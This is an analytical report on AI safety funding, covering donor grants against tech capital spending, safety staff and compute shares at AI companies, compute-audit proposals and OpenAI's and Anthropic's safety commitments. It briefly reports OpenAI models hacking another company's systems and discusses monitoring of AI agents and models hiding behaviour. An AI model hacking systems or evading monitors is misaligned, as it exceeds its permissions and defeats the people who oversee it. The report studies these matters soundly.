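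The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also aims to invest $1 billion over about a year, but most of that is for purposes other than AI safety. The money is meant for curing diseases, helping people through economic change, supporting community organisations and a programme called AI resilience. That programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. It had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September, according to Inside Philanthropy, a news outlet that covers donors. Counting the full $1 billion as AI safety funding would overstate the foundation's contribution several times over.

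### Pledges from Anthropic's founders

Much larger sums may come from people who work at AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven co-founders of Anthropic had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates that the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if each founder owns about 1.8 percent of Anthropic and the company keeps its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Also in February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares, which gave some of them money to donate well before any stock market listing.

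How much of this reaches AI safety depends on when the founders give and which causes they choose. If they gave the $37.8 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $190 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August. If they gave it over ten years and half went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.9 billion a year, about as much as all donors expect to give in 2026. The pledges are not legally binding, and a fall in the company's value would shrink them. Many of the staff have ties to effective altruism, whose donors also support malaria nets and animal welfare.

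Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, applies the same reasoning to new AI fortunes in general. He starts with Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the owners may have about $370 billion to give to charity. His model then reduces this in stages for three factors missing from headlines about the size of the fortunes: wealth that owners cannot yet sell, slow giving, and donations to other causes.

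Money from AI company staff could also compromise the organisations that check the companies. METR, a charity that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. Some critics expect industry donors to avoid groups that want AI development to stop, such as PauseAI, so the campaigners who most threaten the companies' business may gain little from the new money. Transformer has an interest in this debate too, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

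### How the ratio changes

People usually compare these sums with capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Amazon invested $175.7 billion of that. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, adds the software company Oracle and gets $556.9 billion.

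Three-quarters of the expected grants for 2026 is about $1.4 billion, so the four companies invested about $360 for each dollar that donors gave to AI safety over the same nine months.

Capital expenditure is too large a denominator for comparing safety spending with spending on making AI more capable. It includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers that store companies' ordinary files. Many of the new AI chips will be used to answer customers' questions. Safety researchers use some of them too, so comparing capital expenditure with safety grants counts some safety resources as capability spending. Capital expenditure also leaves out the salaries of the people who develop AI, which the comparison should include.

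A better ratio would divide spending on all safety work, including work inside companies, universities and government institutes, by spending on AI research. Large technology companies do not report AI research spending separately from their other research spending, and nobody has a reliable total for safety work. The table below therefore uses two invented figures for the same nine months, $40 billion for AI research and $4 billion for all safety work.

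| | Compared with capital expenditure ($496.7 billion) | Compared with AI research ($40 billion, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety grants ($1.4 billion) | $1 to $360 | $1 to $29 |
| All safety work ($4 billion, invented) | $1 to $124 | $1 to $10 |

The highest ratio is 36 times the lowest, although every calculation covers the same companies in the same months. People who want to show that safety is neglected tend to compare grants with spending on data centres. A company that wants to look responsible can count all its researchers' work on making models reliable as safety and compare that with its research budget. Safety gets much less in every version, but a ratio of 1 to 10 would not shock many people in an industry with a large research budget.

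The change over time is more informative, because the same definitions apply to both years. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) puts the four companies' 2025 capital expenditure at $410 billion, or about $720 for each dollar of safety grants. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives a forecast of $740 billion for 2026, or about $400 per dollar of grants. Grants have grown faster in percentage terms because they started so low, but the dollar gap is widening, since the companies would add $330 billion to their yearly investment while donors add about $1.3 billion.

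### Did donors build the field?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, rejects the claim that AI safety is a poor and neglected field. She has mapped $2.9 billion of funding for organisations concerned with AI risk and alleges that a few wealthy donors built the field. In her view, the number of institutes and campaigns reflects what those donors wanted to fund and is weak evidence of how worried independent experts are.

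Her total is plausible. Manifund's own database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants by November 2026, going back to 2007. Such totals are rough, because AI software assigns most of the cause labels and Manifund (2026) acknowledges that some entries are guesses about donors who publish nothing. They also combine many years of giving. The four technology companies invest $2.9 billion in about 38 hours at their 2026 pace, so her map is consistent with the claim that safety receives far less than AI development.

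Donors partly built the AI safety field, as they acknowledge. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help start organisations it thinks should exist. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and the programme now trains around 100 at a time. Coefficient also supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 grants in Manifund's list, and it has conceded that its dominance leaves the field exposed to Coefficient's own blind spots.

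However, charitable money has started many fields, including much of the independent work on nuclear war, and the source of the money does not show whether the danger is real. Donors also can't account for all the interest in AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the text of safety papers for links to known safety organisations and their funders. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers available for 2026 had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search missed some links, about a tenth by the paper's own estimate, but most of the recent growth comes from researchers outside the donors' network. A sceptic could still reply that the donors made the subject fashionable first.

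Weiss-Blatt's criticism is strongest against using the number of people or organisations to measure expert concern. If one donor funds 20 institutes that all warn of the same danger, their warnings are closer to one opinion than to 20.

### Work that nobody counts

The same 954 papers also support the objection that grant totals miss most safety research. Manifund's table omits the professors' salaries that universities pay and the doctoral students that governments fund. McAleese's estimates of universities' annual contribution ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much loosely related research he included. His best guess was $1 million in a normal year, plus $10 million in 2023 from a special programme of the US National Science Foundation. Gavin Leech, another researcher, has argued that universities contribute about as much as effective altruist donors, even after a steep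 discount for partly relevant work.

The papers allow a rough estimate of total safety spending. If each safety paper without a known link to donors or known organisations represented as much money as a paper with one, the total would be about six times what those donors and organisations spend. Multiplying the grants by six would change their ratio to capital expenditure from about 1 to 360 to about 1 to 60. This probably overstates university spending, since donors also pay for expensive work that produces few conference papers, such as testing new models and advising governments.

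Uncounted work inside companies could have a larger effect on the estimates, because company safety teams have the highest salaries and the most compute. This work is also harder to classify. McAleese credited OpenAI with helping to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made language models less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made them useful enough to become a mass-market product, so counting all or none of its cost as safety spending would be equally misleading.

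These objections make the most extreme ratios unreliable, but they do not show that safety is well funded, because universities may do relevant research and still leave important problems unstudied. Of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, only nine dealt with control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

### Can the field use more money?

Low spending is a problem only if more would help, and some grantmakers have doubted that it would. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy before it changed its name, agreed with critics that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

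Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, is more optimistic about the projects and more worried about the shortage of staff to assess them. Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving early in 2026, regularly saw proposals there that probably deserved money but were rejected or long delayed because nobody had time to study them. Hazell's quick guess is that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. If they handle $1.85 billion in 2026, that is $31 million to $62 million each. Hazell was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, but Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main limit.

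The two accounts are compatible. Few good proposals may arrive unprompted, but a grantmaker with time to look for a founder or suggest a larger plan can create more. Coefficient Giving now works this way. It has simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute that will bring top mathematicians into AI safety, and did so 12 days after first discussing the idea with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Faster decisions get money to good projects sooner, but give grantmakers less time to notice when a project is bad.

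The supply of skilled people is harder to increase than funding. If the technical workforce kept growing by 21 percent a year while grants more than tripled, money per worker would rise about 2.7 times in a year. There are plenty of applicants, so the shortage seems to be of experienced researchers who can lead teams. MATS, a training organisation, admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants and can't take many more without finding more mentors. Money does help some people move into the field. BlueDot Impact, another training organisation, has made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity.

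Small projects still lack money while large donors struggle to spend theirs. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme run by Manifund, had $1 million to distribute in its first round and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Other donors may have funded some of them.

Compute is the easiest way to spend more without hiring, because researchers can run larger experiments on more capable models. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets, and the chip maker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. Some campaigners would prefer to spend billions on advertising and building a mass movement, which could start immediately because the media companies already exist. Such a campaign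 might change the priorities of voters, who rank AI low among their concerns, but it could also make AI safety a partisan issue and harder to legislate on.

Extra money would stop helping altogether only if diminishing returns were severe. If the $1.3 billion that donors are adding in 2026 does only a tenth as much good per dollar as the $566 million they gave in 2025, it would still have the effect of another $130 million at the 2025 rate, an increase of 23 percent. The added money would be worth its cost only if each dollar given in 2025 prevented at least ten dollars of expected harm.

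## Safety's share of staff and compute inside AI companies

AI companies publish little about how much of their work goes to safety. An outside count in March 2026 found that about 3 percent of the staff at four leading companies worked on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. Both figures are small, and both depend heavily on what counts as safety work.

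### A count from LinkedIn profiles

For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate from public sources how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies, which had declined to say. According to the full column in Mint, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four companies have more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety's share is at most about 3.4 percent.

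Glass.ai collected LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online material, then picked out staff who seemed to do safety work. It defined safety work broadly, including making models act on human values, security, and keeping chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also looked into what people with vague job titles, such as "member of technical staff", worked on. The count includes fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

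This method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Bug hunters are usually not employees, so the 373 may include some who are not among the 11,000. But Glass.ai would probably miss an engineer whose profile never mentions safety. For the true share to be 10 percent, it would have had to miss about two of every three safety workers.

McAleese's count was much lower, at 90, probably because he defined safety more narrowly. He counted only technical staff and included Meta instead of xAI. The 11,000 employees include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, so safety's share of research staff must be higher. If 5,000 of them developed or studied AI, the 373 would be about 7 percent of that group.

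OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the real number, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

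Anthropic's objection is plausible. An engineer who trains Claude, its AI model, to refuse requests for help with weapons may work alongside one who trains it to write code and have the same job title. But the companies could easily produce a better count from their own personnel records. Until one of them does, 373 is best read as a low estimate, and outsiders can't tell how far it falls below the true number.

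### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published some of its own figures in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help), and how a company divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects that draw power and can log every job, so outsiders have more to check than they would with a researcher's account of their own time.

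Safety work accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The ratio of safety to other research was therefore about 1 to 16. This gap is far smaller than the 1 to 360 ratio of safety grants to capital expenditure, because it compares safety research only with other research.

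News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Business Today describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which AI systems carry out themselves. That fits Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation, not safety.

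Business Today's version has more support, but the other reading is possible. One policy Anthropic discussed would limit the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting that limit would want to know the current share. The 6 percent figure is the same under both readings, so it is the safer one to use.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. If work served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the 6 percent figure excludes all such work, including some research that reduces risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting a high number, and this choice makes the figure harder to dismiss as self-serving.

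A single week is also a poor guide to a year, because the amount of compute used for research varies from week to week. Suppose a company's safety teams use 6 units of compute every week. Their share is 10 percent in a week when all research uses 60 units, but it falls to 5 percent when a large training run raises the total to 120. The share might rise in the weeks before a release, as staff test the new model.

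One company's share also can't represent the whole industry. Anthropic's may well be above average, since its founders left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety, and nearly a third of the people Glass.ai found worked there. Companies are also more likely to publish a number they feel they can defend. This is only a weak reason to suspect lower figures elsewhere, because a company may have other reasons to keep its computing plans private.

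Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is worth a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that paid for AI research, and the July week was typical, safety's 6 percent share was worth about $300 million over the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. By comparison, the donors on Manifund's list together expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Even if research used only a quarter of the compute, the safety share would be worth $600 million a year, nearly 20 times the top of McAleese's range for Anthropic's entire safety team in 2023. The research share is a guess, but almost any realistic value would make this one company's safety compute comparable in value to a large donor's yearly grants.

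### What the other companies disclose

Mark Chen of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved towards safety. OpenAI hasn't given the starting share or the new total, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. If the shift was in percentage points, a starting share of 2 percent would have risen to between 7 and 12 percent, and a starting share of 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. The top of the second range would match the share that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023.

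Some of the shift may be monitoring, where one AI model checks what another is doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI introduced safety monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If that means 20 extra units of compute for every 100 units monitored, then monitoring half of a company's computing would add 10 units to every 100 and take about 9 percent of the new total. That is within Chen's range, but no public evidence shows that monitoring explains the shift.

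Monitoring catches bad behaviour in models a company already runs, while safety research tries to find out how to build models that behave well. Anthropic has also been expanding its monitoring, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact review to most internal use of its advanced agents. A company that counts both as safety work can raise its safety share by running more agents that need monitoring.

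Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published figures for safety's share of compute or staff, and Meta was not among the companies that Glass.ai examined. Such figures would be useful to independent evaluators. Ghaffary reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe.

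Companies could report safety's share of their staff and compute without revealing it to competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies track the number of researchers and the distribution of compute. Because a detailed breakdown could reveal commercial plans, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. An industry total would show whether safety was keeping up overall, but it would hide which company did least.

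### Research with two purposes

Anyone reporting safety's share has to decide how to count research that makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, a tool that traces how a model reached its answer might expose deception or help engineers repair a failed training run. The chips run the same calculations for either purpose, so no one can tell from compute records how much of the project was for safety.

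The rule for counting work that helps both safety and capability can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to work that helps only safety, 80 to work that helps only capability, and 14 to work that helps both. For the same research, safety's share is 6 percent if the company counts the mixed work as capability, 13 percent if it splits that work evenly, and 20 percent if it counts all of it as safety.

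In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) use the strictest rule, counting work as capability research if it improves capability at all, regardless of its effect on safety. They want to check whether companies have really slowed down, and a looser rule would let a company keep improving its models by labelling the work as safety research. They admit that they can't draw a precise line between the two kinds of research, but argue that its exact position matters little as long as nothing counted as safety research improves capability much.

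Their rule is less suitable for judging whether safety is neglected. A training method that made every chatbot more honest would not count as safety work if it also made chatbots slightly more useful. If a law or public ranking rewarded a high safety share, the rule would also give managers a reason to avoid projects that improve both safety and capabilities, even though companies are especially likely to adopt the results of such projects. Counting half of each of these projects as safety work would avoid that problem, but it would tempt managers to attach a safety purpose to every capability project.

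### From chip records to a published share

Dean and Larsen's method starts with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. For a research job, the company records who owns it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, any AI agent that started it, and any further jobs it started. For customer work, the company also records whether the results later feed into training, because customers' conversations can improve the next model, in which case some of the compute used to serve customers is partly capability work.

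The company next converts its chip hours to a common unit, such as one hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Otherwise, an hour on an old chip would count as much as an hour on a new one. If safety teams use 10,000 hours on old chips while other researchers use 90,000 hours on chips three times as fast, safety gets 10 percent of the hours. But the other researchers' use is equivalent to 270,000 hours on the old chips, so safety's share of the compute is 3.6 percent. Real chips are harder to compare, because one may be better at training models and another at running them, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the conversion rates they use.

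AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of what the company might publish afterward.

| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% |
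| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% |

With these illustrative numbers, one company could honestly report several different shares for safety. If all the research in the last row is safety research, safety gets 4 percent of total compute, or 6 percent of research compute (4 out of 68). Adding the checks for misuse brings the share of total compute to 8 percent. Then leaving idle chips and customer service out of the total brings it to 11 percent (8 out of 72). Two companies that use their compute in exactly the same way could therefore report 6 percent and 11 percent.

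Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and an account of any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent for one report, but 97 percent over six reports. These odds assume that a reader could tell from the company's own description that a project was mislabelled.

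Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen also want false statements to carry a penalty. A chief executive who could be held liable for a wrong number would probably have it checked first. They would first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later require them in financial reports or under a stronger regulation.

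### Ways to cheat

In Dean and Larsen's diagram of the process there are seven points of attack, five of them in the logging of jobs and two between the database and the published figures. They worry most about two methods of cheating:

- **Outside compute.** A company could have experiments run on chips that its own records do not cover, for instance by a partner.
- **Misclassification.** It could file capability research under another heading, for instance by describing work on better training data as a study of reliability.

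Either can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. A team that knows its project will look better under a safety heading may start describing it that way and come to believe the description. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also warn that executives might deceive the auditor, or that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

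They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, which would be accurate enough to verify one. In their examples, capability research takes 66 percent of compute without a slowdown (counting the customer work that feeds into training) and 20 percent with one, so the 46-point drop would still be detectable with an error of 6 points.

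The same error would be far too large for measuring safety research. If it applies to a company's total compute, it is bigger than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in the example. An auditor could confirm that a company had cut its capability research by two-thirds but not be able to tell whether safety research received 4 percent of its compute or almost none.

Outside checks have begun on a related question, the pace of AI development. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the testing charity METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, interviewed its researchers, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details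 were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. An audit of compute would face the same difficulty, because a list of a company's largest research jobs would reveal much of its plans. Readers would have to trust the auditor, so its independence would matter as much as its access.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety and publish all the code and results that come from it, with limited exceptions. This would avoid most of the need to sort safety research from capability research, because a company that used the reserved compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors. The exceptions are the plan's weak point. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish, and a company could try to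 hide capability work among them. Publication would also spread the benefits of dual-purpose research to every developer, including careless ones.

### What a share can show

Even an accurate share of compute would measure only part of what safety research needs. Business Today reports that Anthropic cautions that some safety work depends more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, in August Anthropic's monitoring software screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents doing research and engineering, and blocked about one in 47,000. Around 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. More compute would let the company screen more decisions, or screen them more carefully, but people would still have to work out what went wrong in the high-priority cases.

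Staff numbers can also mislead, because a small team can be enough. The column in Mint treats it as a sign of neglect that one person was the main author of Claude's "Constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines. But the same column points out that about a dozen people, in a workforce of roughly 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research for which Google DeepMind's chief executive shared a Nobel Prize. Those researchers had the advantage that they could compare each predicted shape with one that laboratories had already measured. Safety researchers often have no known answers to check their results against, particularly when a model may be hiding its behaviour.

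Chan and colleagues think this could make safety research harder to speed up with AI than capability research. If so, safety's share of research results would shrink even if its share of compute stayed the same. Suppose safety gets 6 percent of research compute, and AI tools double what safety researchers achieve with each unit of compute but triple what everyone else achieves. Safety's share of total output would fall from 6 percent to about 4 percent. To detect this, Chan and colleagues recommend testing how well AI performs each kind of research and asking staff how much it speeds up their work.

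A safety team's budget can also grow quickly while its share stays the same. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing about fourfold a year, so a safety team with a constant 6 percent would have four times as much to spend after one year and 16 times as much after two. That growth is more reassuring if making AI safe is mostly a matter of solving a fixed set of problems, because 16 times the resources should allow the team to solve many more of them, whatever the rest of the company does. But if each more capable model brings new dangers, safety work has to keep pace with capability work, and the share matters more than the amount.

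It isn't possible to tell from either number whether more compute would help. It would help at once if safety teams are turning down good experiments because they can't get chips, but it would achieve very little if their chips sit idle while they look for people who can design experiments. A company could show which is the case by publishing how many proposed safety experiments it rejects or delays for lack of compute.

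## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and other voluntary commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It named no one outside the company to check that it kept this commitment, and it closed the team ten months later.

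### What 20 percent could mean

The words "secured to date" tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. That fixed amount would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. The wording also did not specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

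The table assumes that OpenAI's compute could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023 and doubled every year after that.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200 units) | Year 3 (400 units) | Year 4 (800 units) | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
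| A fifth of the total every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows the most generous reading of the pledge. It fits OpenAI's wording least well, but the South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power. Faster growth would shrink the other shares further. If the total quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has recently, 20 units would be 0.3 percent of it by the fourth year.

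Compute that arrives late may also do less good. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. In this model, early safety research is especially valuable because its findings lower every later risk. OpenAI's wording allowed the company to leave most of the work until the end. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, and a promise in that form would grow with the company's budget.

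### Refused requests and resignations

Six people familiar with Superalignment's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got much less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

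Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

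Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members (about 25) to other work.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares, so readers can't weigh their motives. But former staff, including Leike, gave similar accounts under their own names. William Saunders (2024) told a Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". None of them published a figure for the compute the team received.

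The departures went beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person. He said about 16 remained by August.

### OpenAI's answer

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to control far more capable ones. This approach is defensible, since researchers can check their ideas against a model that exists. But it differed from the plan OpenAI had announced in 2023, when it warned that existing methods would not work on superintelligence.

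In July 2024 a group of US senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking how it would meet the 20 percent pledge or, if it would not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. It added that the compute had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

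OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports that answer, because the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make ChatGPT and other current models safe. Under the 2024 description, safety work on those current models could count towards the 20 percent.

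The original four years end in July 2027. OpenAI may well keep the promise in this looser sense, because the amount is now small for a company of its size. If its compute has grown twentyfold since July 2023, 1 percent of its compute today would equal 20 percent of what it had then. OpenAI has not published the starting amount or a running total, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met the pledge or is far behind.

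OpenAI has since closed at least two more teams with related work:

- **AGI Readiness** advised the company on how well prepared it and the world were for AGI. It closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready.
- **Mission Alignment**, a group of six or seven people, helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist and moved the others to different teams. The company called this a routine reorganisation.

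The end of Mission Alignment is much weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment, because the team worked mainly on communication and had never been promised compute. A company can also close a team and continue its work elsewhere, and OpenAI still tests the alignment of its major models. But closing a team may leave nobody responsible for requesting resources, and it makes it harder for outsiders to track where the people and compute went.

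### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training more capable models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate for them. This could have been far more expensive than OpenAI's pledge of a fixed share, since it applied whatever Anthropic's competitors did.

Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

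Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping model training while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most capable models.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped write the new policy, gave the further reason that employees come under pressure to find a model safe, or to interpret the safety standard loosely, when a finding of danger would halt the business. He thought the company would describe risks more honestly if the description did not automatically trigger a pause, and would work harder towards safety goals it could realistically meet.

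Karnofsky (2024) had expected such promises to change. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published shortly before he joined Anthropic, he compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests in practice and then improves. He argued that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so it was better to make rough commitments now than to wait for polished ones that would come too late.

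Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Chris Painter of the testing charity METR warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's concern about pressure on employees is plausible, but the new policy reduces that pressure without ending it, because a company that reports on its own risks still has a commercial reason to find them acceptable. His product comparison justifies frequent revision, but this revision removed the requirement that would have been hardest for Anthropic to meet.

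Anthropic's chief executive still makes a looser form of the promise. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. TheZvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover that he was wrong.

### A six-week delay

Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. No security incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals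 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

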